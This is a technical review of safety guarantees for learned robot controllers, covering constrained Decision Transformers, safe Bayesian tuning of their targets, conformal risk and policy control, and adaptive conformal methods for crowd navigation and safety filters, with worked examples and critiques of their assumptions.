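One way to get a bound is to combine the router with PRO-SPECT. The proof requires only that the route in step 1 includes every point, so a Transformer could supply the order and the algorithm would divide it into tours. This would save little time, because the division is the slow part. A faster method would keep the Transformer's own recharging stops, calculate the risk of each tour and accept the route if the total is within budget. Otherwise it would check the next sampled route, and use PRO-SPECT's plan if none passes. The bound would then be as good as the travel-time model, however poor the network. But picking the fastest route that passes favours routes whose travel times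 the model underestimates, so errors in the model matter more than they would for a route chosen at random.

If the designer doesn't trust the model, they can calibrate its predictions with the split conformal rule. The score of a past tour is the energy it used minus the energy the model predicted. The router's mask adds the resulting bound q to every prediction and allows a tour only if the total is within the battery's capacity. For four tours at 1.25% risk each, the rule needs at least 79 past tours. The designer can also score each mission by its worst tour, which accounts for correlated wind within a mission and needs only 19 past missions for a 5% threshold. As with other calibrated margins, adding q changes the tours, so the designer would have to recalibrate.

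However, conformal calibration does not justify reallocating risk during a mission. Its 1.25% risk per tour is an average over calm and windy days. If the first tour uses far more energy than predicted, the day is probably windy and the next tour's risk is probably above 1.25%. If each tour's share of the risk budget is fixed in advance, the union bound still limits the average risk over all days. A planner that reallocates risk during the mission must estimate the next tour's risk in today's wind, which requires either a model or calibration data from similar days.

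## A Transformer policy whose safety target is tuned in operation

An operator has to retrain the risk-aware router to change its failure threshold. A Decision Transformer instead takes the desired result as an input. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on recorded runs to predict each action from the past states and actions and the total reward still to come in that run (the reward-to-go). In operation, the user specifies a total reward, and the network imitates runs that achieved it. The reward-to-go in the spacecraft planner works the same way.

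This input can be used to adjust how cautious the policy is. In *Decision Transformer-Based Drone Trajectory Planning with Dynamic Safety-Efficiency Trade-Offs*, Ji, Song and colleagues (2025) used the number of obstacles near the drone as the reward. Their training flights all came from planners that avoid collisions, so a high count indicates a direct route close to obstacles and a low count indicates a wide detour. The adjustment worked in simulation and on a real drone, but no theorem limits the crash rate at any setting.

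### Asking for a reward and a cost

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a policy that takes two targets, a total reward and a total safety cost. In one task, a simulated robot earns reward for running round a circle and incurs a cost at every step outside a permitted zone narrower than the circle. The user might ask for a reward of 80 and a cost of 10. After each step, the program subtracts the reward earned and the cost incurred from their respective targets.

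The two targets can conflict. Suppose the user asks for a reward of 120 at a cost of 10, but the best recorded run within that cost earned 80. Liu and colleagues add a copy of that run to the training data, relabelled with a reward of 120 and a cost of 10, so that the network learns to miss the reward target rather than the cost target. On five tasks with a cost limit of 10, their network's average normalised cost (the cost divided by the limit) was 0.72. It was 1.54 without the relabelling, and 4.42 for an ordinary Decision Transformer with an added cost input.

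*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the full method can miss its target. With a limit of 20, the cost was 1.12 times the limit on Drone-Circle and 2.23 times the limit, or about 45, on Ant-Circle, where a four-legged robot runs in a circle. Doubling the limit to 40 reduced the same network's cost on Ant-Circle to about 32.

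One cause of such misses is luck in the data. Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route, which earns a reward of 1 at no cost, or a shortcut, which earns 2 but incurs a cost of 10 in one run out of ten. If the user asks for a reward of 2 and a cost of 0, every matching run in the data is one where the robot took the shortcut and happened to incur no cost. The network therefore always takes the shortcut, at an average cost of 1, and more data would not change this.

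Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the gap between the requested and the expected cost by

C · ε · (1/p + 2) · H²

Here C is a constant, ε is the chance that a step departs from a deterministic rule, p is the lowest probability that a recorded run has exactly the requested totals, and H is the number of steps. With C = 1, ε = 0.1%, p = 1% and H = 300, the bound is 9,180, but a run that costs at most 1 per step cannot cost more than 300. The inequality as printed also limits only how far the cost falls below the requested total. Applying the theorem to the cost avoided at each step would limit how far the cost exceeds that total, which is the limit required for safety.

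### Tuning the targets and leaving the network alone

Wachi and colleagues' method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL, freezes the trained network and searches for a good pair of targets while the system operates. It models the achieved cost as a function of the two targets with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a standard deviation for every pair. The standard deviation is small near pairs already tried and large far from them. A second Gaussian process models the reward. The search works as follows:

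1. Start from a pair of targets known to be safe, called the seed.
2. Run 20 episodes with the chosen pair, and update both models with the average reward and cost.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the cost of each pair, which is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Add to the safe set the pairs that these bounds show to be within the cost limit b.
4. Try the most uncertain pair in the safe set whose result could enlarge the set.
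5. When little uncertainty remains, choose safe pairs by their upper confidence bound on the reward.

The division into an exploring and an optimising phase follows *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018). For M candidate pairs and an allowed failure probability Δ, the multiplier at trial j is

a_j = √(2 ln(M j² π² / (6Δ)))

where π is the circle constant. A Gaussian quantity lies more than a standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−a²/2), which for this multiplier is 6Δ/(M j² π²). Adding this up over all M pairs and all trials gives exactly Δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The safety theorem follows: with probability at least 1 − Δ, every pair the method ever tries has an expected cost of at most b. This single probability covers the whole search, whereas the confidence in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method applies to each round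 separately.

For a worked update, keep the target reward fixed and vary only the target cost. Let b = 20, M = 100 and Δ = 5%. Before any trial, the model predicts a cost of 10 with a standard deviation of 4 for every target, and the correlation between targets a distance d apart is r = exp(−d²/50). The seed is a target cost of 5. Its 20 episodes have an average cost of 8, with a measurement noise of standard deviation 1. The updated model is then

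mean = 10 + (16/17) · r · (8 − 10)

variance = 16 − (16²/17) · r²

The multiplier for the second trial is 4.36. The last column shows the bound with a multiplier of 2, which many programs use instead.

| Target cost | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper bound | Upper bound with multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1 | 0.97 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| 7 | 8.3 | 1.78 | 16.0 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 2.34 | 18.6 | 13.1 |
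| 9 | 8.6 | 2.84 | 21.0 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 4.00 | 27.4 | 18.0 |

A target of 8 is now safe to try, but 9 is not. With a multiplier of 2, even a target of 20 would pass, although the trial at 5 provides almost no evidence about it.

The operator can change the limit b between episodes. The confidence bounds describe the network's costs and hold for all targets at once, so the same confidence level 1 − Δ covers the old limit and the new one. If b drops to 15, the program removes targets 7 and 8 from the safe set and can continue with target 5. If b drops to 12, no target in the table passes, and the operator needs another controller or a better-tested seed. The theorem does not cover a change during an episode, because each trial measures the cost of a pair over a whole episode.

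### What the assumptions cost

The theorem concerns the expected cost per episode. An Ant-Circle episode has 500 steps, so if each step outside the zone costs 1, a robot that spends 4% of episodes entirely outside and the rest entirely inside still meets a limit of 20.

The argument for using a Gaussian process assumes nearly deterministic transitions. Under this and several technical assumptions, Wachi and colleagues prove that the gap between requested and achieved totals is a Gaussian process plus a small bias and a remainder that vanishes as the training data grow. The safety theorem then assumes that the cost is exactly a Gaussian process, without the bias or the remainder. In a very random environment, like the one with the shortcut, the bias may be large.

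The model's correlations and noise level must also be right. The experiments used a standard smooth correlation function, with a length scale of 5 for the cost on every task. If the true cost in the worked example jumped to 30 between targets of 5 and 8, the next trial would break the limit despite its upper bound of 18.6, and data from the seed could not reveal the jump beforehand.

Earlier methods of this kind have had trouble with the same step. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that all previous implementations they knew of replaced the proven multiplier with a constant, usually 2, which voids the guarantee. A valid multiplier in their setting requires an upper limit on the norm of the unknown function, loosely a measure of its size and roughness, and they know of no way to get this limit from ordinary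 engineering knowledge. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a limit that is too low easily leads to safety violations, while one that is too high can stop exploration altogether. Wachi and colleagues avoid the norm by assuming that the cost function is a random draw from their Gaussian process, which an engineer can hardly check either. The method in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) does not require a correct model, but it allows violations at a chosen rate.

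The printed rule for enlarging the safe set also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the cost changes with the targets. The rule adds a new target if the upper bound at a known safe target, plus L times the distance between the two, is at most b. With L = 2, it can add a target of 8 from the seed (12.3 + 6 = 18.3) but not 9 (20.3). If L is too low, the method may admit unsafe targets, and if L is too high, it never adds any targets to the seed.

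Fiedler and colleagues propose relying only on a Lipschitz constant and a hard limit on measurement noise, because engineers can interpret both. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues, however, that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. A hard noise limit would also be very loose here, since one disastrous episode of 500 steps can add 25 to an average over 20 episodes.

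Wachi and colleagues set L to 0 in their experiments. With L at 0, their rule as written would admit every target as soon as one passed, so the program presumably checks each target's own upper bound, as in the worked example. This check is sound without a Lipschitz constant if the Gaussian process model is correct.

The last requirement is a safe seed. Wachi and colleagues call this assumption mild because the user can ask for a low reward and a low cost, and their seeds have target costs between 0 and 5. But a network that incurs a cost of 45 when asked for 20 could also exceed a target of 5. Someone has to establish that the seed is safe, and any tests run to do so take place before the guarantee applies.

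### Results on nine tasks

Wachi and colleagues compared their method with six others on nine simulated locomotion tasks, with a cost limit of 20 and five runs per method. A normalised reward of 1 matches the best recorded run. The rewards in the table are averages over the nine tasks.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Highest normalised cost | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provably Lifetime Safe RL | 9 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
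| CPQ | 8 | 3.06 | 0.00 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer, fixed targets | 7 | 2.23 | 0.72 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 6.60 | 0.45 |
| CCAC | 4 | 7.62 | 0.56 |
| BEAR-Lag | 3 | 12.35 | 0.38 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1 | 27.00 | 0.78 |

CPQ, which treats actions outside the data as unsafe, met the limit on eight tasks but earned almost no reward. Tuning the targets reduced the normalised cost on Ant-Circle from 2.23 to 0.77, while the reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. On Hopper-Velocity, where the fixed targets had been too cautious, tuning raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83. The method also met a limit of 40 on all nine tasks with the same networks. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because it could learn from new episodes while the others had only the recorded data.

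Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur, because the guarantee is probabilistic and an accurate Gaussian process is not always available. Their plots of the search show most trials within the limit and a quick return after a violation. Some of these violations may be noise, since the average cost over 20 episodes can exceed the limit of 20 even when the expected cost does not. But the theorem guarantees that, with high probability, no trials are unsafe, so repeated violations would suggest that the Gaussian process model is wrong.

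Other researchers have changed the network instead. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a diffusion-based method that met a cost limit of 10 on 36 of 38 tasks, and tests limits that change within an episode. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) found that a constrained Decision Transformer severely violates its limits when several safety budgets change to combinations missing from the training data. Their replacement performs better in tests. Neither method has a bound like Wachi and colleagues'.

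### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods can limit an expected cost without a model of the cost function. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the split conformal rule from error probabilities to expected losses. Let s be a setting that makes a system more cautious as it rises, such as a safety margin, and let each run have a loss between 0 and 1 at every setting. With n calibration runs and a risk threshold b for the expected loss, the rule picks the smallest s for which

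(total loss of the calibration runs at s + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ b

For n = 99 and b = 5%, the total loss can be at most 4. If the loss is 1 when a robot strays further than s from its plan and 0 otherwise, at most four calibration runs may exceed s. The rule then sets s to the fifth-largest score, as split conformal prediction does.

The proof assumes exchangeable runs, a most cautious setting at which every loss is at most b, and losses that never increase with s. If the designer also knew the new run's loss, they could pick the smallest s at which the average loss over all n + 1 runs is at most b. By exchangeability, the new run's expected loss would be at most b. The actual rule replaces the unknown loss with 1, its largest possible value, so it picks the same setting or a more cautious one. Because losses never increase with s, the expected loss is still at most b.

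Without this monotonicity condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. Suppose there are 5,000 settings, and a run at any of them crashes with probability 50%, independently of the others. With ten calibration runs and b = 10%, the rule accepts any setting that has no crashes, since 1/11 is about 9%. A given setting has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 5,000 passes is 99%.

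More data reduces the excess over b. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that with m settings and n runs, the excess is of order √(ln m / n). Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 0.03 for 5,000 settings and 10,000 runs.

Controllers can easily violate the condition. The Ant-Circle network incurred a higher cost with a target cost of 20 than with a target of 40, so a designer could not safely use this rule to choose its target.

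### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy that is known to be safe and a new one that performs better but may not be. Their method limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. If p₀ and p₁ are an action's probabilities under the safe and the new policy, the combined policy chooses it with probability proportional to

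min(p₁, β · p₀)

The combined policy matches the safe policy when β is small and the new one when β is large. Suppose the safe policy overtakes a slow vehicle 10% of the time and otherwise waits, while the new one overtakes 80% of the time. With β = 2, both actions get a weight of 0.2, so the combined policy overtakes half the time.

Records from the safe policy are enough to choose β. Suppose they contain 1,000 decisions, including 100 to overtake, of which 20 broke a safety rule. Waiting never broke one. With β = 2, overtaking becomes five times as common as in the records, so each of the 20 violations counts five times, and the estimated risk is 100/1,000, or 10%. As in conformal risk control, the method allows for the worst outcome of the next decision, which raises the estimate to 105/1,005, or 10.4%. β therefore has to be lowered to about 1.8 to keep the expected loss within a 10% risk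 threshold.

The expected loss need not rise steadily with β, so the method searches upwards from the safest value and stops before the first one that fails. The guarantee for losses between 0 and 1 is

expected loss ≤ b + max(b, 1 − b) · ε

where ε measures the average relative change in β when one calibration point replaces another. With b = 10% and ε = 5%, the bound is 14.5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) also relies on stability. It shows that monotone losses make the standard rule stable, and that stability is what controls the risk.

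The user can change b without retraining either policy, but the safe policy must itself meet the new threshold. The guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration data, and only if the mix of situations stays the same. It also assumes exact weights for the old data. These require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on three kinds of problem, none of which involved controlling a machine:

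- **Medical answers.** A related rule that tunes a filter for false claims kept the share of false claims at or below every target. It retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.
- **Choosing training data.** On three data sets, the policy kept violations at the 20% threshold while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the safety constraint.
- **Designing sequences.** Without control, more than 80% of a language model's proposed sequences were soon infeasible. Thresholds above 60% gave slightly better final designs than no control, because the model wasted fewer trials.

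A constrained Decision Transformer outputs a probability distribution over actions, so it could supply both policies for a robot, one from cautious targets and one from ambitious ones. Long episodes make this difficult. If β limits each step separately, the robot gradually reaches states that are rare in the safe policy's records, and the mix of situations changes. If β limits the whole episode, the ratios of all its steps multiply. With β = 2 and 300 steps, the new policy can make the chosen actions only about 0.2% more likely per step on average, which leaves very little room for improvement.

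## A robot among pedestrians that adjusts its caution at every step

Conformal calibration needs data that resemble the conditions the robot will meet, but in a crowd those conditions can change within a minute. For example, when a lecture ends and people start to hurry, a predictor that worked well for people strolling becomes inaccurate. The robot can instead use an online rule that makes it more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each step without one, though this guarantees only a long-run error rate.

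### Adaptive conformal inference

The split conformal rule uses one error level α throughout. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) replaced it with a working level a(t) that changes at every step. Suppose the robot predicts where a pedestrian will be one step later and draws a circle around that point. The radius is the distance that a share 1 − a(t) of past prediction errors stayed within. The robot then sees where the pedestrian went. It sets e(t) = 1 if the pedestrian was outside the circle (a miss) and e(t) = 0 otherwise, and updates the level:

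a(t+1) = a(t) + γ(α − e(t))

α is the target error rate and γ is the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095, which widens the next circle, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.0005. If the level is 0 or less, the circle is infinite and a miss is impossible. If the level is 1 or more, the circle is empty and a miss is certain.

These two extremes keep the level between −γ and 1 + γ. Only a miss can lower it, and no miss can happen once it has reached 0, so it never falls more than γ below 0. The same argument works at the top. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

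a(T+1) = a(1) + γ(αT − number of misses)

which rearranges to

(number of misses)/T − α = (a(1) − a(T+1)) / (γT)

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any sequence of movements, even if the pedestrians are trying to fool the predictor. If the level starts at 0.05, the difference a(1) − a(T+1) lies between −0.96 and 0.06. The error rate is therefore within 96/T of the threshold, and the robot needs 9,600 steps, or 16 minutes at ten steps a second, to be sure of coming within one percentage point.

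The 96 applies only when the robot has too few misses, which means it was too cautious. Too many misses are dangerous, but after T steps the miss rate exceeds 5% by at most 6/T. The robot therefore never has more than six misses beyond 5% of its steps, and after one minute its miss rate is at most 6%.

A programmer can easily break this guarantee by resetting negative levels to 0. Suppose people keep speeding up, so that each prediction error is larger than all the earlier ones and every finite circle misses. Under the original rule, a miss lowers the level from 0.0005 to −0.009, and the next 19 steps use an infinite circle, so one step in 20, or 5%, is a miss. With the reset, only one step with an infinite circle follows each miss, so half of all steps are misses. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the rule to the errors of a learned model of the environment and explicitly requires that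 negative levels not be reset.

### A drone and a frisbee

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies the rule to motion planning. Its planner looks ten steps ahead and needs a circle for each step. The robot can check a ten-step prediction only ten steps later, so it keeps a separate level for each look-ahead distance and updates it using the latest prediction it can check at that distance. Model predictive control then finds a path that stays clear of every circle.

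If the circle for the next step contains the obstacle and the robot stays outside the circle, they cannot collide. Dixit and colleagues use this fact and the coverage bound to prove that the probability of being safe at a step, averaged over time, is at least 1 − α minus a term that shrinks like 6/T. But the theorem assumes that the planner always finds a path, while the coverage bound relies on infinite circles, which no path can avoid. They respond that a physical object can accelerate only so much in one step, so some finite radius is always large enough. In a dense crowd, circles of that radius may still leave no way through. Their program also clips the level to between 0 and 1, which voids the bound.

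Dixit and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone that had to dodge a frisbee, with 1,000 runs per setting. With a 5% threshold, the planner found a path at every step in 81% of runs, compared with 98% when a Kalman filter supplied Gaussian error estimates. In those runs, both methods always avoided the frisbee. The adaptive circles let the drone pass closer to it, with an average minimum distance of 2.7 instead of 4.3. They blame the missing paths on sudden jumps in the size of the circles when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

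### Conformal decision theory

A circle that has to contain a pedestrian grows after any bad prediction, even one about somebody on the far side of the square. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) drop the circles and adjust the decision itself. Let λ be a setting that makes the robot bolder as it rises, such as a speed limit, and let ℓ(t) be a loss between 0 and 1 that the robot observes after each step. With a risk threshold ε for the average loss and a step size η, the update is

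λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t))

A bad prediction now matters only if it leads to a loss.

With prediction sets, the infinite set is always available to stop the errors. A robot has no such option, so the theory has to assume one. It calls a family of decisions *eventually safe* if there are a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K with the following property: whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens around the robot. K can be more than 1 because a moving robot needs time to brake. If λ does not start more than η below λ_safe, then after any t ≥ K steps

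average loss ≤ ε + ((λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

The proof starts with the same sum as before, which gives an average loss of ε + (λ(1) − λ(t+1))/(ηt). The rest of the proof shows that λ never falls below λ_safe − Kη. If it did, there would be a first time this happened. Since λ falls by at most η per step, it must have been below λ_safe at each of the K preceding steps. The average loss over those steps was then at most ε, so the updates cannot have lowered λ overall. λ was therefore already below λ_safe − Kη at the start of those K steps, which contradicts this being the first time.

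Suppose a delivery robot starts with a speed limit of 1 metre per second and counts a loss of 1 at each step when someone is within a metre. With a loss threshold of ε = 5% and a step size of η = 0.1, a bad step lowers the limit by 0.095 and a good one raises it by 0.005. If 0.2 metres per second is safe after K = 10 steps, the average loss over t steps is at most 5% + 18/t. At ten steps per second, this bound is within a percentage point of the threshold after three minutes.

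Whether any speed is safe in this sense depends on the task. Lekeufack and colleagues also simulate a robot that picks items from a conveyor belt. The chance of dropping an item rises in proportion to the belt's speed, up to 20% at full speed, so a slow enough belt satisfies the assumption that a safe speed exists. The rule kept failed grasps within the 5% threshold without being given the relationship between speed and failures, and limiting the average failure rate is sensible when each failure does little harm. The assumption is false for the delivery robot, because someone can walk right up to it however slowly it moves.

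### One video of a campus crossing

The pedestrian experiment uses one video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead recordings of a university campus. Lekeufack and colleagues added a virtual robot that had to cross a busy area, always from the same start to the same goal. Because the pedestrians were recorded beforehand, they neither make way for the robot nor stop to look at it.

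The robot's planner trades progress towards the goal against distance from the nearest predicted pedestrian. The weight on that distance is λ, so a higher λ makes the robot more cautious. The controller raises λ when the nearest actual pedestrian is less than 2 metres away and lowers it when everyone is further away. The comparison planner used adaptive conformal inference with an error-rate threshold of 1% and avoided the resulting prediction sets.

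| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance to nearest person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on distance | – | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0 | 27.2 s | Yes | 0.08 m | 5.2 m |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.01 | 26.7 s | Yes | 0.80 m | 4.6 m |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.1 | 24.7 s | Yes | 0.79 m | 4.8 m |
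| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | No | 1.14 m | 3.8 m |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 s | No | 1.12 m | 4.0 m |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m | 3.6 m |
| Fixed high weight on distance | – | Never arrived | No | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

The conformal controller was faster than adaptive conformal inference at every step size, and it avoided collisions at every one except the lowest. Lekeufack and colleagues attribute the other method's collisions to its prediction sets. Sometimes the sets grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times they grew so large that the robot had no path and stopped, and a pedestrian walked into it.

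The theorem concerns the average distance to the nearest person, not collisions, so it does not explain the controller's better record. Every run in the table met the 2-metre target, including the one by the planner with no weight on distance, which kept an average of 4.1 metres and still hit someone. A large step size probably helped by making the robot react strongly as soon as someone came close, but a single crossing is too little evidence to tell how often that would work.

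Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*, combined the theory with a barrier filter and tested it on the same dataset. The filter changes the robot's planned movement as little as possible while meeting a barrier condition for each pedestrian, and λ loosens or tightens those conditions. The loss measures how much looser the conditions were than perfect predictions would have made them. In one scene, they tried loss targets of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The average loss came within 0.02 of the target every time, but the robot was in collision for 0, 0, 4, 0 and 18 video frames respectively. It was in collision for 14 frames without any adjustment. With perfect predictions, it was still in collision for 13 frames because it did not follow its commanded velocity exactly. Huriot and Sibai state that their method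 does not guarantee collision avoidance.

On the crossing from the first experiment, the adjustment reduced the number of collision frames from 13 to between 2 and 6. Larger step sizes tended to help, but above a certain size the filter sometimes had no action that met all its conditions.

### Misses that come in clusters

The main objection to these guarantees is that a long-run average does not limit when the errors happen. A robot could repeatedly treat the whole square as occupied for 19 steps and ignore everyone on the twentieth. Its error rate would be exactly 5%, although its prediction sets would contain no information about the pedestrians. Adaptive conformal inference ends up doing nearly this when its predictions are useless, as in the example where people keep speeding up.

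Long clusters of misses can also follow a quiet period. Suppose a crowd stands still for 1,900 steps, just over three minutes, to watch a street performer. The predictor is exactly right every time, so all the recorded errors are zero and the level climbs from 0.05 to 1. Then everyone walks off, and every prediction is wrong by a metre. The level falls by 0.0095 per step, but the circle's radius stays at zero until 1 − a(t) exceeds the share of zeros among the recorded errors. This takes about 100 steps, so for ten seconds the robot plans as if its predictions were perfect. Over all 2,000 or so steps, the error rate is still 5%, as guaranteed. If the robot keeps only the last 30 errors, it misses 24 times in a row rather than about 100.

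Lowering the threshold would make the robot too cautious after a miss. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the union bound to the steps of a path. A limit of 5% over 50 steps then requires a threshold of α = 0.1% per step. With a step size of 0.01, one miss takes the adaptive level from 0.001 to about −0.009, and the robot needs 899 steps without a miss to bring it back to 0. It would treat the whole square as occupied for a minute and a half after every miss. The union bound also needs a probability for each step, and the adaptive rule supplies only an average.

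Fixed calibration can bound the probability that a whole plan fails. In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, Yang, Lee and Han (2025) divide the allowed failure probability among the steps of the planning horizon and calibrate a prediction-error radius for each step. They reserve their most accurate predictor for the pedestrians most likely to collide with the robot. But their guarantee assumes that the calibration paths are independent samples of the behaviour the robot will meet, and that pedestrians never react to the robot.

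### Better step sizes

A larger step size shortens the clusters but makes the sets swing between too wide and too narrow. The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which the designer rarely knows. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have recently performed best. It also bounds the coverage error over short periods in terms of how fast the ideal level moves.

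Guarantees closer to a single step need further assumptions and can still be loose. The 2021 paper gives one for an environment that switches between hidden states, once the process has settled down. If the ideal level moves by 0.0001 per step on average, even the most favourable version of the theorem, with the best step size (about 0.014), allows a typical gap of up to 12 percentage points between the chance of a miss and the threshold. For a threshold of 5%, that would permit a 17% chance of a miss.

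Liang and colleagues prove that the average error rate stays close to the threshold without using infinite sets. They multiply the safety margin by a factor, raise the factor after a miss and keep it within fixed limits. Their theorem assumes that a larger factor always makes misses less likely and that the upper limit is enough to bring the error rate below the threshold. A designer would most want to check these assumptions in a crowd that has just changed. In their simulation with three moving obstacles, a version of the planner without the adaptive margins collided.

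Larger experiments show that running several step sizes in parallel does not prevent clusters of misses. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) presents GenSafeNav, a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning under a safety constraint, which uses parallel step sizes to estimate the uncertainty about each pedestrian. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, tested GenSafeNav's uncertainty circles in a simulated 12-metre square with 20 people. The circles were supposed to contain 90% of pedestrians' positions one step ahead. When a stream of people crossed the robot's route, they contained 88% after 10 steps, a low of 52% after 40 steps (ten seconds into the run), and 91% after 80 steps.

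They replaced the circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction of past errors. This raised the figure at 40 steps to 74% and roughly halved the area of the sets. They also changed the training so that the weight on safety depends on the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision. Each entry is based on 1,250 episodes.

| Crowd | GenSafeNav | Ellipses and new training |
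|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Crossing the robot's route | 26.8% | 21.4% |
| Merging into the robot's route | 19.9% | 13.3% |
| Speeding up during the episode | 30.1% | 24.3% |

The new version does better in every unfamiliar crowd, but it still collides in one-eighth to one-quarter of episodes. Li, Guo and Li acknowledge that the coverage guarantee does not apply to either version, because both cap the radius at 1. Better sets may also not be enough to prevent collisions in the crossing test, where people walked at about 1.8 metres per second and the robot's top speed was about 1 metre per second.

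### A fallback that the robot checks first

A robot with no safe path must still do something, and stopping may not be safe. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) separates planning from checking. The planner treats the circles as a penalty rather than a hard constraint, so it always produces a path. A second program checks whether that path stays clear of every circle. If it does not, the program checks a short list of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down or braking while turning. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

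The guarantee includes these failures. The share of steps in which the robot comes too close to someone is at most

δ + r(T) + (share of steps with a missed pedestrian) + (share of steps with no certified action)

where δ is the risk threshold for the error rate, a missed pedestrian is one that the robot's tracking failed to pick up, and r(T) shrinks to zero over time. The bound no longer assumes that a safe action always exists, but it is useful only if the last two terms are small. A stationary robot surrounded by people would add to the last term at every step.

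The term r(T) also shrinks slowly, roughly as 1.6C/ln T, where the designer chooses the constant C. With C = 1, r(T) is still 15 percentage points after an hour at ten steps a second. A smaller C tightens the bound but makes the circles infinite sooner when errors accumulate.

In simulated crowds of 4 to 12 people, the method collided in two of 90 runs and reached the goal in time in at least 80% of runs in every setting. Two collisions in 90 runs are consistent with a true collision probability of up to about 7%. A planner that used adaptive conformal inference to set hard constraints rarely collided but often ran out of time. With eight people moving in random directions, its prediction sets repeatedly became infinite, and the planner reached the goal in only 20% of runs.

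When Guo and colleagues compared calibration rules in the same crowd, the robot using their rule reached the goal in 100% of runs and took half as long, but it collided in 20% of runs, against 10% with adaptive conformal inference. Reaching the goal counts as a success even after a collision, so the success rate is a poor measure of safety. If each figure comes from ten runs, as in the main comparison, the two rules differ by one collision.

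Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot with a camera and a laser scanner. They point out that the calibration covers errors in predicting where people will go but not errors in measuring where the people and the robot are now.

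## Safety filters whose switching threshold follows observed errors

A fixed switching threshold works well only if the learned safety score is about equally wrong everywhere. In the car-following example, the score for a gap p and a closing speed v is V = p − v²/(2B), where B is the braking deceleration. Suppose the score assumes B = 100, but the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 80. At a closing speed of 10, the score is too high by 0.125. At 40 it is too high by 2, so a gap of 9 gets a score of 1 even though a crash is unavoidable. A threshold of 0.2 covers the error at 10 but not at 40. A threshold of 2 covers both, but it makes a car closing at 10 brake at four times the gap it needs.

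Learned scores have this problem less predictably, because a network's errors tend to be largest in states that were rare in its training data. The online rule that widens the circles a robot keeps around pedestrians can also raise a switching threshold after observed errors.

### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the rule to robots that see through a camera. An encoder network compresses each image into a short vector, the latent state. A second network computes Q, a learned Hamilton-Jacobi score for taking a given action in that state. V is the highest score of any action, and the backup policy takes the action that achieves it. The task policy is the controller that pursues the goal. The filter repeats five steps:

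1. After each action, encode the new image and compute the score the action should have had in hindsight, R(t) = 0.02·l(t) + 0.98·min(l(t), V(t+1)). Here l(t) is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the two weights come from a discount factor used in training.
2. Record the error S(t) = max(Q(t) − R(t), 0). It is one-sided because only overestimates of safety are dangerous.
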